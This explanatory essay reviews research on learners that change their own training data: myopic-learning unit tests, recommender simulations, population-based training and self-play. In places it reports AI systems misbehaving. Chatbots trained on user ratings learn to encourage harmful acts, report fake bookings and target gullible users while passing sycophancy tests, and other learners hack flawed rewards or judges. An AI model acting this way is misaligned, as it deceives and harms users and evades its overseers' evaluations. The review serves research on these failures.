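A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, one that flips a coin averages −1/4, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The slope is −1/2 because raising $p$ adds 1/2 per unit to the reward at the present step and subtracts 1 per unit at the next. A learner trained only on the present reward therefore ends up always defecting, which is the behaviour the designers want in this test.

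The inner loop is REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0. REINFORCE is a standard method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The reward also depends on the previous move, but under a fixed policy that move is independent of the current one, so it only adds noise that averages out. The part of the reward that depends on the current move pushes $\theta$ towards defection by an average of $\tfrac12\,\alpha\,p(1-p)$ per step.

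Krueger and colleagues also varied $\beta$, the immediate effect of cooperating, which is −1/2 in the table. Long-run reward is then $(1+\beta)(1-p)-\tfrac12$, so cooperating raises it whenever $\beta$ is above −1. Cooperating lowers the present reward whenever $\beta$ is below 0, so the two incentives conflict only when $\beta$ is between −1 and 0. At $\beta=0$ cooperating does not affect the present reward, and above 0 even a myopic learner should cooperate. They ran these versions as baselines, to distinguish a systematic pull towards cooperation from random wandering or a failure to optimise.

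### What happened when PBT was added

Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests almost every time. With PBT, which here scored each learner only on the last step of the interval, they often failed. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that failures were more common with short intervals and large populations. In the prisoner's dilemma, PBT produced much cooperation only when intervals were short and populations were large.

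A large population helps because selection can only choose among the learners present. For a learner to start out cooperating at least 88% of the time, its initial $\theta$ must be below −2, which happens about once in 44 draws. A population of 10 has a 21% chance of containing such a learner, while a population of 1,000 contains about 23 of them. PBT perturbs the learning rates but not $\theta$, so it relies on random starts and inner-loop noise for variety in $\theta$.

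Short intervals help because the inner loop has less time to undo the behaviour before the next round of copying. In the prediction test with a learning rate of 0.01, a prediction of 0.6 drifts back below 0.5 in about 18 steps on average. An outer loop that acts every 10 steps has a fair chance of copying it in time, but one that acts every 100 steps has very little. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates 88% of the time takes roughly 2,250 steps to fall to 50% at a learning rate of 0.01, and about 23 steps at a rate of 1. PBT copies the learning rate along with $\theta$, so copying cooperators will tend to spread low learning rates too, which slow the shift towards defection. That last effect follows from the arithmetic; the paper doesn't report the learning rates that survived.

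Selection on a single step is also noisy. Suppose $\sigma^2=1$ in the prediction test, and compare a learner that has settled on 0 with one that has settled just above 0.5. The second has a lower average loss, 1.25 against 2, but it beats the first on any one step only about 66% of the time. PBT can still favour the second learner, because it repeats the comparison after every interval and the winners keep their predictions.

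The same inner loop, with the same loss or reward, behaved as intended on its own but quite differently under PBT. Krueger and colleagues set out to demonstrate this, and in these environments they did. But they deliberately made the hidden strategy easy to find, so the results don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

### Why it happens even when the interval is one step

PBT produced cooperation even with an interval of 1, when it compares learners after every step and judges them by that step's reward. The natural explanation for the cooperation, that the outer loop optimizes over a longer horizon than the inner loop, doesn't cover this case. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation between a learner's present policy and its past moves is a second mechanism. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the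 benefit of that earlier cooperation.

One can see this by comparing a learner that defects 20% of the time with one that defects 80% of the time, once each has kept its policy for at least two steps:

| Reward at this step | How it arises | Defects 20% of the time | Defects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Cooperated, then defected | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | Cooperated twice | 64% | 4% |
| −1/2 | Defected twice | 4% | 64% |
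| −1 | Defected, then cooperated | 16% | 16% |

The two learners get the best and worst rewards equally often. Otherwise, the mostly cooperative learner usually gets 0 and the other usually gets −1/2. PBT therefore copies the mostly cooperative learner more often and replaces it less often, even though its score covers only one step.

The paper's appendix describes a case with five learners, no inner loop and an interval of 1. All five cooperate until one, A, switches to defecting. After each step, the program copies the best learner over the worst. This replaces the worst learner's policy but leaves the previous move in its environment unchanged.

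| Step | A | B | Other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | 0 | A over B |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | 0 | B over A, which changes nothing |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | A cooperator over A |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | A cooperator over A, which changes nothing |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | A cooperator over B |

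Krueger and colleagues stop after the second step and describe the exchange as a cycle. The table continues it under the same rules. No more than two learners defect at once, and none defect after the fifth step. A learner gains from defecting only once, in a copy of the environment where the last move was cooperative. After that, its own previous defections reduce its reward.

Now suppose all five learners defect and one switches to cooperating. It gets −1, the lowest score, and the program overwrites it before it can benefit. So with an interval of 1, a population of cooperators can resist defection, but a lone cooperator can't take over a population of defectors. With an interval of 2 it can, because it gets −1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and PBT counts only the second, which beats the −1/2 that the defectors get. The longer interval makes it easier for cooperation to start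 in this example, whereas in the full experiments shorter intervals led to more cooperation. The example leaves out the inner loop, which pushes towards defection on every extra step.

### A longer horizon on its own

Krueger and colleagues looked for algorithms that had only one of the two mechanisms, so that they could separate them. To test the longer horizon alone, they replaced PBT in the outer loop with a second copy of REINFORCE. This outer loop adjusted the same policy to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps, where $T$ is the interval, but it didn't compare or copy learners.

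Some cooperation appeared, but only when $T$ was above 1. The reward table explains why. Raising the probability of defecting adds 1/2 per unit to each of the $T$ rewards. It also takes 1 per unit from each reward that follows a move made within the interval, and there are $T-1$ of those. The slope of the total is

$$\frac T2-(T-1)=1-\frac T2.$$

At $T=1$ the slope is 1/2, so the outer loop pushes towards defection, as the inner loop does. At $T=2$ the two effects cancel, and from $T=3$ on the outer loop pushes towards cooperation, with a slope of −4 at $T=10$.

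The outer loop also has to outweigh the inner loop, which takes $T$ steps, each with a slope of 1/2, for every outer-loop step. If we treat the policy as roughly constant within an interval, the inner loop's pushes at $T=10$ add up to 5, more than the outer loop's 4. With equal step sizes, the learner would therefore still drift towards defection. To prevent this, the outer loop's step size must be at least a quarter larger. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the failures come from adding any sufficiently powerful meta-learning, rather than from PBT in particular. Here, "sufficiently powerful" means roughly that the outer loop's push is larger than the inner loop's total push over an interval.

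### Q-learning fails without an outer loop

The control for correlation used Q-learning without meta-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, called its Q-value. With a discount factor of 0 and nothing to observe, an action's Q-value is the average reward that has followed it. The learner picked a random action in a tenth of steps and the action with the higher Q-value in the rest.

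This seems as short-sighted as a learner can be, but it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in 3 of the 5 runs in the main text. The appendix gives 30 runs, including those five, and 10 of them failed, so a third is the better estimate of the failure rate.

The failure comes from pooling old and new rewards. Suppose a learner goes through long phases in which it mostly plays one move and tries the other in 5% of steps. These are the average rewards in each phase:

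| Phase | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Within each phase, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But most cooperative moves happen in the cooperating phase, when rewards are high, and most defections happen in the defecting phase, when rewards are low. If the learner pools the phases, the two moves can look equally good. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. REINFORCE avoids it because it updates on each reward as it arrives and keeps no averages from earlier policies.

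A short run shows how the learner returns to cooperation. Suppose it has defected once, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperated 19 times, for a reward of 0.

1. It tries defecting at random and gets 1/2. The average for defecting rises to 0, level with cooperating.
2. It cooperates, but it is now playing against its own defection and gets −1. The average for cooperating falls to −0.05, so defecting looks better.
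3. It defects three times, for 1/2, −1/2 and −1/2. The average for defecting rises to 0.17, then falls to 0 and to −0.1.
4. Cooperating looks better again. The first cooperative move gets −1, which lowers its average to −0.095, still just above −0.1. The next gets 0, and the learner carries on cooperating.

The reported Q-values fit this account. In the failed runs, both were about −0.07. When the two averages are equal, each must equal the learner's overall average reward, which is $-p/2$. A value of −0.07 therefore means the learner defected 14% of the time and cooperated 86%, within the range that Krueger and colleagues observed. In the runs that passed, the Q-values were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the bottom row of the table, and with a gap that wide the learner has no reason to switch.

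To get this result, Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row, with its reward of −1/2, and fixed the starting state as "cooperated". Without a start of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting. The cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, compared with the usual 3,000, though they say they haven't proved that it would last forever. I read this as an existence proof that setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee a myopic learner, and that meta-learning isn't the only thing that can reveal the incentive. Nothing here suggests that Q-learning often fails in this way from an ordinary start.

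### Does the cooperation last?

A later theoretical paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), bears on that unproved point. It studies learners of this type in settings where the reward depends on the policy as well as the action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, whatever the closed box contains, yet people who take only the closed box tend to end up richer.

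In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues analyse, taking one box yields 10 or 0 and taking both yields 15 or 5. The probability of getting the higher amount equals the probability that the policy gives to taking one box. Dividing these rewards by ten and subtracting one gives 0 or −1 for one box and 1/2 or −1/2 for both, which are the rewards in the unit test, where cooperating corresponds to taking one box. The only difference is that getting the higher amount depends on the learner's actual last move in the unit test and on its policy in Newcomb's problem.

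Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the learner follows that policy. Only taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and only defecting is ratifiable in the unit test. They also proved that a learner that keeps switching can divide its time in stable proportions only between actions that are equally good when it always plays them. Always cooperating yields 0 and always defecting yields −1/2, so this result would rule out a lasting mixture of the two.

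However, the proofs assume that random exploration fades to zero, and in the unit test it stayed at a tenth. They don't contradict the runs of 50,000 steps, but they suggest that the mixture depends on continued exploration, which one could test by gradually turning exploration off. If exploration fades so fast that the learner stops trying one of the moves, the requirement weakens and allows any policy that always plays the same move, including always cooperating. The details of exploration could therefore affect whether a learner meant to be myopic actually becomes so.

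Economists have found related behaviour with two separate learners. This matters to them because pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derived a formula for learners without memory, including a simple form of Q-learning. As the players stop experimenting, the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether they end up cooperating or defecting. The learning rate, like the setting in the unit test, looks like a technical detail but changes the behaviour.

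*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies a program that plays against a copy of itself and remembers both players' last moves. It proves that the program can move from always defecting to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. The starting point matters here too, because the initial Q-values must be suitably optimistic. But these learners value future rewards, and Pavlov is stable only if the discount factor exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. For the payoffs in the unit test the threshold is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The proof therefore can't explain the cooperation that Krueger and colleagues saw, and their discount factor of 0 would be enough to rule out that explanation.

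### Repeating the tests on larger systems

None of this later work repeats the original experiments. Evan Hubinger wrote code to reproduce parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, which could help others check the results, but the code alone adds no independent evidence. The original experiments also covered only single-task meta-learning with tiny learners, so they don't show what a large network would do if the hidden strategy were hard to find.

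*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which shares an author with the paper, later proposed trying the prisoner's dilemma on language models. A system is consequence-blind if it doesn't act in order to influence its environment. Ordinary pretraining should produce a consequence-blind model, but might not if, for example, the model imitates people in its training text who plan ahead.

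A problem the post points out is that the test evaluates learning algorithms, not finished models. A language model has to get the goal from somewhere. Explaining the game in a prompt is easy, but the result may depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating someone who would. A commenter on the post considers this a central obstacle. Another suggestion there is to use material far from the training data, perhaps an invented language, so that simple imitation wouldn't help.

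The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. According to the post, a failure under this training would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and the model shouldn't be deployed until someone has investigated. That seems too quick, given that a Q-learner with only two averages failed the same test. A fair version would also fine-tune a freshly initialised network in the same way, and count only the difference between the two as evidence about the pretrained model. A pass would be hard to interpret too. The original paper is probably in the training data, and the game is so simple that a capable model might recognise it and defect because it knows that defecting passes the test.

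## Recommenders and language models

The unit tests used learners with one or two adjustable numbers. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, in which a small neural network predicts which articles different readers will click. This is closer to a real product, although the readers are still simulated with only a few lines of arithmetic.

### A simulated news site

The site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a loyalty, which sets how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. Every step follows the same sequence:

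1. A reader arrives. The more loyal a type is, the more likely the reader belongs to it.
2. The recommender sees the reader's type, predicts which article the reader will click, and puts one article in the top position.
3. The reader clicks an article, with probabilities that depend on the type's interests.
4. The type's loyalty rises in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article rises by a fixed amount, and the program then rescales all its interests so that their squares add up to 1.

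Let $g_x$ be the loyalty of type $x$ and $W_{x,a}$ its interest in article $a$. Showing $a$ to a reader of type $x$ has these effects:

$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+0.03\,W_{x,a},\qquad W_{x,a}\leftarrow W_{x,a}+0.003\ \text{(then rescale)}.$$

The change in loyalty produces covariate shift, and the change in interests produces concept shift.

Suppose a type begins with equal interest in all ten articles, which the rescaling puts at 0.32 each, and the recommender shows it the same article 100 times. Its interest in that article rises to about 0.56 and in the other nine falls to about 0.28. If the other types' loyalties stay the same, its share of visits grows from 10% to about 29%, which gives it more chances to become loyal. In the experiments, a single type usually made up all the visits after a few hundred steps.

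Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the site. The copies started out identical and then diverged. Each recommender learned from clicks by gradient descent. In the PBT trials, the program also copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate ones every 10 steps, without perturbing any settings.

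With PBT, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. But a more accurate recommender shows readers more of what they like, which raises their loyalty faster whether or not the outer loop favours this. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared shift at equal accuracy. PBT produced more shift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

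They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive that PBT reveals. But the shift may have been smaller at low accuracy simply because recommenders with PBT reached any given accuracy sooner, so their readers had less time to change. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy isn't a clean control either, because accuracy in this simulation partly results from the shift. Context swapping, which should stop a learner from benefiting from its own earlier influence, made little difference to the shift under PBT. It is unclear how much of the extra shift came from selecting recommenders for their influence and how much from faster learning.

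The simulation's rules make every recommendation change the reader. The experiment can therefore show that PBT increases the change, but it gives no evidence that real recommenders change their readers. The results also held only when the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

The published formulas also rule out an average accuracy of 60% for any recommender. The squares of a type's interests add up to 1, so no article can have more than about a 24% chance of a click. Either the code scaled the interests differently or accuracy meant something else, and anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to find out which.

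### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Language models that learn from their users' ratings have a similar incentive, and ordinary training can reveal it without an outer loop. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. The users were simulated:

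1. The chatbot has many short conversations, with one or two replies in each.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program takes the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.
4. It trains the chatbot to make replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The cycle then starts again with the updated chatbot.

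They tested four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Users tempted by drugs, gambling or violence | Support for what they want to do | Encourage them |
| Booking a trip or a table, when the booking tool fails | News that the booking worked | Report a booking that didn't exist, or talk the user out of it |
| Users unsure about something harmful, such as skipping medication | Good experiences after they go ahead | Play down the risks so that they go ahead |
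| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except some about risky decisions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked about taking a little before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

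Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and connect it to ADS, but most of it doesn't involve a change in the data. The user who wants encouragement already wants it when the conversation starts, and the chatbot only learns to supply it. The medication example is closer to ADS, because the chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, which affects how the user rates the next reply. Training scores the conversation as a whole, so the first reply gets credit for the later rating. This violates an assumption of the argument about outer loops, that the inner loop gives no such credit.

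These effects also don't last, because each conversation begins with a newly generated user, so a chatbot never interacts with users its earlier versions have changed. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, since theory suggests longer horizons should make manipulation worse. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

### Singling out vulnerable users

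Many real users would object if a chatbot encouraged an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixed population. Some users were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could earn good ratings from them, and the rest rated such replies badly. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on its advice.

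Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to treat them differently. In one comparison, it received nearly identical profiles of a restaurant owner who shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot suggested looking for the causes of his anger when the profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more when the profile described him as easily led.

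The way the program chooses examples may help explain why so few users are enough. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve gameable users, and the program would choose ten as good examples. If those three users rated flattering replies higher than almost anyone rated careful ones, their conversations would be three of the ten, so 2% of users would account for 30% of the good examples.

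The chatbot can learn to target gameable users even when the profile doesn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the first messages gave subtle clues or none, it could still use the user's second message to tell the two groups apart. It then behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others, so it often misjudged the user.

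Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, because those tests don't contain the clues that set off the behaviour.

These results show that ordinary training can produce manipulation when the ratings reward it, but they give little evidence of how often this happens with real people. In the experiments, the booking tool failed every time, harmful decisions reliably led to good experiences, and a language model supplied the ratings. Williams and colleagues chose these conditions to show that the behaviour could emerge, and they left how often it occurs in real use to other experiments.

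### Population-based training for language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) combined PBT with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Their method, PBPT, trains eight copies of a Qwen3.5 model in parallel and regularly scores them on a validation set. Validation scores for language models are noisy, so PBPT replaces learners less readily than ordinary PBT does. Only the bottom two are eligible for replacement or new settings. If one is far behind the best, it copies a strong learner's weights, takes about half of that learner's settings, and perturbs the result. If the gap is moderate, it keeps its weights and changes only its settings.

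They tested it on logic puzzles (Enigmata), a mixture of maths, science, programming and instruction-following (Nemotron), and two sets of personal-assistant tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld and Gaia2). They compared it with eight separate training runs that used the same amount of compute. The table gives test scores over the last fifth of training, first averaged over all eight learners and then for the learner with the best validation score.

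| Benchmark | Average, separate runs | Average, PBPT | Best learner, separate runs | Best learner, PBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, tuned settings | 75.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Enigmata, poor settings | 40.9% | 76.4% | 45.9% | 76.7% |
| Nemotron | 49.3% | 60.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0% | 84.7% | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8% | 63.2% | 68.4% | 64.2% |

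PBPT also had the higher average on Gaia2. Its advantage was largest when the initial settings were poor, because the separate runs deteriorated and never recovered. With well-tuned settings on Enigmata, PBPT's best learner was barely better than the best separate run, and on AppWorld's challenge tasks it was worse.

Much of the benefit came from copying weights. On Enigmata, copying weights without changing the poor starting settings reached 70.1%. On Nemotron, changing settings without copying weights reached only 52.2%, compared with 60.6% for the full method. The argument about data shift also depends heavily on this copying.

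PBPT therefore has a strong outer loop, and its training data change in response to the learners. On Enigmata, the outer loop can change how often each of 35 puzzle families appears in training. In the run with poor settings, the middle 80% of the final sampling weights ranged from 0.14 to 5.28. On the other benchmarks, training can repeat tasks that a learner solves only some of the time, so the learner's results affect what it practises next.

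But the argument also requires that a learner can raise its score by changing the data on which the outer loop compares learners. Here it can't, because the validation tasks are fixed before training and nothing a learner does makes them easier. A learner can still gain from practising on more useful puzzles, but it does so by becoming more skilled, which is what Xu and colleagues wanted.

Even with a fixed validation set, a method can raise the score without changing what the model has learned. PBPT could adjust the evaluation temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are during validation and testing, and a lower temperature can improve the score. When Xu and colleagues fixed the temperature on Nemotron, the average fell from 60.6% to 58.6%, still well above the separate runs. Some of that drop may be chance, since repeating the full method with another random seed gave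 59.8%.

Mistakes in marking are a more serious weakness. In the original Enigmata data, about half the boards in one sliding-tile puzzle had no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" earned about half the marks. Xu and colleagues corrected this and many other errors before their main experiments. Otherwise, a learner that learned to do this would have scored better, and PBPT could have copied that learner. On Gaia2, a language model judges part of each answer, including its tone and plausibility, so selection could also favour answers that get high marks from the judge without being better. The judge is the untrained base model and, unlike the learners, doesn't change, so this would be reward hacking and not ADS.

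### If users supplied the score

The situation would be different if PBPT compared the eight chatbots by their users' satisfaction and each chatbot served its own group of users for months. A chatbot's score would then depend partly on how it had affected those users earlier, so one that had made its users dependent or easier to please could come out ahead.

PBPT copies weights only when the gap between a learner and the best one exceeds both 5% of the best score and the standard deviation of the scores. If one chatbot reached 75% satisfaction by making its users easier to please, and the others were spread between 69% and 72%, the bottom two would be far enough behind to be replaced. Leaving aside older saved copies, each would copy one of the top three at random, and so have a one in three chance of acquiring the behavior. If the behavior raised satisfaction only to 72%, the gap would be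 too small for any copying. This rule slows the spread of small advantages, whatever their cause, but does little to slow the spread of large ones.

Timing would matter too, because PBPT can act again as little as 40 minutes after a change to a learner, far too soon to measure most effects on users. To include those effects, a developer would have to compare the chatbots over weeks. In the unit tests, longer intervals gave the inner loop more time to remove the unwanted behaviour. But if the chatbots also trained on user ratings, the inner loop might strengthen it instead, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The inner loop would favour manipulation that earns reward within a conversation, and the outer loop would also select for effects that last from one conversation to the next.

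All this assumes that each chatbot keeps its own users. The advantage would disappear if users moved at random among the eight chatbots, as with recommenders that share readers.

### Outer loops in deployed products

YouTube already uses an automated outer loop on its recommender. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to the ranking model's optimiser, architecture or reward. A fast loop trains candidates and tests them on logged data. A slow loop gives the most promising ones some live traffic and compares them by the measures YouTube ultimately cares about. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results. The team treats this as a two-level problem, with the ranking model's training as the lower level.

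The measured gains are small in percentage terms, though YouTube has billions of users. One new reward, which takes account of whether a viewer is actively engaging with the site, raised the main metric by 0.05% across YouTube and 0.17% on the part of the site where it ran.

This outer loop has less control than PBT because it selects configurations and trains a new model for each, so one model's habit would reappear in a later model only if the configuration made it likely. The most obvious way this could happen is through the reward. If some reward led the ranking model to narrow viewers' tastes, and narrower tastes improved the metrics during the trial, the outer loop would tend to select that reward. The ranking model already estimates the long-term value of its choices, so it isn't myopic either. Wang and colleagues report how the metrics changed, but they don't report whether the viewers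 changed.

Other companies and research groups are building similar systems. *RecHarness* (2026) describes several in which language-model agents write and test improvements to recommenders. In *CORAL* (2026), an agent repeatedly intervenes in a recommender and adapts to the measured effects.

People largely run the outer loop for Meta's social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, the last eight of which came after the public launch on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in July 2024. For each version, the team trained on recent conversations, using models that predict which replies people will prefer. The team then tested the new version for seven days on a random group of users. Engagement rose in seven of the eight tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

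That measure, engagement depth, is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbots at all, so it can rise when light users leave. Suppose 50 people chat for 10 minutes a week and 50 chat for 30, an average of 20. If half of the light users stop, the average among the rest rises 17% to 23.3 minutes, although nobody chats for longer. Meta's second measure, engagement breadth, would fall in this case because it counts the days each person was active and includes people who were never active. Both measures rose in the most successful versions, so departures alone are unlikely to explain the increase in depth.

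These tests also limit what Meta's process can select for. Random assignment spreads users affected by earlier versions across both groups, so those effects give a new version no advantage. A new version can still score better through its effects on its own users within the seven days, including making them more attached to the chatbot. Nie and colleagues don't test whether users' preferences changed, and their measures can't distinguish improvements in the chatbot from greater dependence on it.

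Version 12 failed in a different way. When scored by a model trained to predict people's preferences, its replies won 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted the preference model, and it now treats win rates above 65% as a warning sign. The live test revealed the problem because it measured what users did rather than what a model predicted they would like, but a change that made users themselves more engaged would have passed it.

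### Evidence that users or their feeds changed

The clearest field evidence comes from a short-video platform's campaign to encourage users to go to bed, which backfired. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities reminding viewers to sleep, but only to a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, compared with the control group. Overall use remained higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

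Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, so it got little evidence that they would like them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept showing more related videos afterwards. Similarly, the agent that never tried the unknown option got no evidence that could have led it to choose that option.

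The experiment shows that what a deployed recommender displays can affect the data it later receives and therefore how it later behaves. That supports the first premise of the argument. But the platform's staff chose the promotion, and neither the recommender nor an outer loop selected it for its effect on users. In Luo and colleagues' account, the recommender discovered tastes that people already had. If so, it improved by learning about its users rather than by changing them.

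Older studies that Krueger and colleagues cite are harder to interpret. One followed 50,000 American internet users and found that heavier users of social media and search engines saw more opposing views but were also further apart ideologically. Another found that a recommender offered a narrower range of options over time. Neither finding shows that a recommender narrowed anyone's tastes. Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. That justifies investigating those platforms, but the cases are too few to establish the cause.

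Better evidence is hard to get. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a review of research on recommenders' influence, notes that experiments on real platforms must follow the platforms' policies and usually observe users only briefly. Simulations can run for as long as researchers like, but their results depend on the assumptions built into them, as with the simulated news site.

None of these studies isolates an outer loop as the cause of a change in users. A platform could test for this with two sets of recommenders that have the same inner loop and serve separate, randomly chosen groups of users. In only one set, it would replace the worst recommenders with copies of the best. After some months, it would switch both groups to the same fixed recommender, which had trained on neither group. If the users from the set with copying were then easier to predict, the outer loop would have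 changed them.

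## Training tasks made by learners

In most of the systems described so far, learners influenced their data as a side effect, but some training methods include that influence by design. In self-play, a model writes the tasks that it or another model then trains on. When several agents learn together, each agent's behaviour is part of what the others learn from. Auto-induced distributional shift is unavoidable in both cases and is often the purpose of the method, so the shift alone doesn't indicate a problem, and who gains from it matters more.

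| Outcome | Learner's own score | Designers' aim |
|---|---|---|
| Intended influence | Rises | Met |
| Exploitation of a flawed reward | Rises | Not met |
| Collapse that benefits no one | Falls or stays low for every learner | Not met |

### What a proposer gains from broken tasks

In self-play for language models, a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a checker, such as a Python interpreter, marks the answers. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty. Often one model is both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, trained a model this way without any tasks written by people. This approach is attractive because a proposer can keep writing harder tasks, whereas a fixed set of problems stops being useful once the model can solve them all.

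The proposer's reward depends only on how it changes the solver's data, so its incentive to change that data is clear without an outer loop. The simplest reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Another common choice is $1-2\,|s-\tfrac12|$, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The table compares the two rewards on four tasks that ask what a program prints, assuming that the solver fully understands the second and third programs.

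| Task | Success rate $s$ | $1-s$ | $1-2\lvert s-\tfrac12\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard but fair program | 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A program that prints three items in random order | 17% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| A program that prints one of two words at random | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A program that crashes and has no output | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under each reward, the task with the highest reward teaches the solver nothing. Absolute Zero used $1-s$ but gave zero reward for tasks that the solver never solved. That rules out the crash, but the random order then gets the highest reward.

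A perfect checker solves only part of this problem, because a proposer can still write tasks that are valid but useless. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trained a model to write Rust code using formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets its specification. The paper describes the resulting signal as one that training can't exploit, which is reasonable if it refers only to the solver's reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They found that self-play stopped improving over long runs, and they argue that the proposer had learned to write artificially complex problems that didn't help the solver. They added a third role, a guide, which scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to theorems the solver hasn't yet proved. After 200 rounds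 with the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each.

### A gate on the training data

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to keep self-play stable: better rewards and a gate that controls which tasks enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to predict the output of Python programs.

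1. With the proposer's prompt, the model writes a program and an input.
2. The gate runs the program twice. It admits the task only if both runs finish and give the same output.
3. With the solver's prompt, the model gives 16 answers to each task it trains on.
4. Training updates the model on the rewards of both roles.

The solver was trained with one of two rewards. A grounded solver was rewarded for matching the program's real output. A consensus solver was trained without the real output, and the reward for each of its 16 answers was the fraction of the 16 that agreed with it. The proposer's reward was $1-s$, with $s$ estimated from eight further attempts. Those attempts were marked against the real output if the proposer was grounded, and against the output the proposer had claimed if it was ungrounded.

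Pu and colleagues repeated all their experiments on a controlled version of the task, using an invented language with 15 operators that the model had never encountered. Each program in this language outputs a single whole number, which is the same on every run. Accuracy started at about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the invented language.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
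| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
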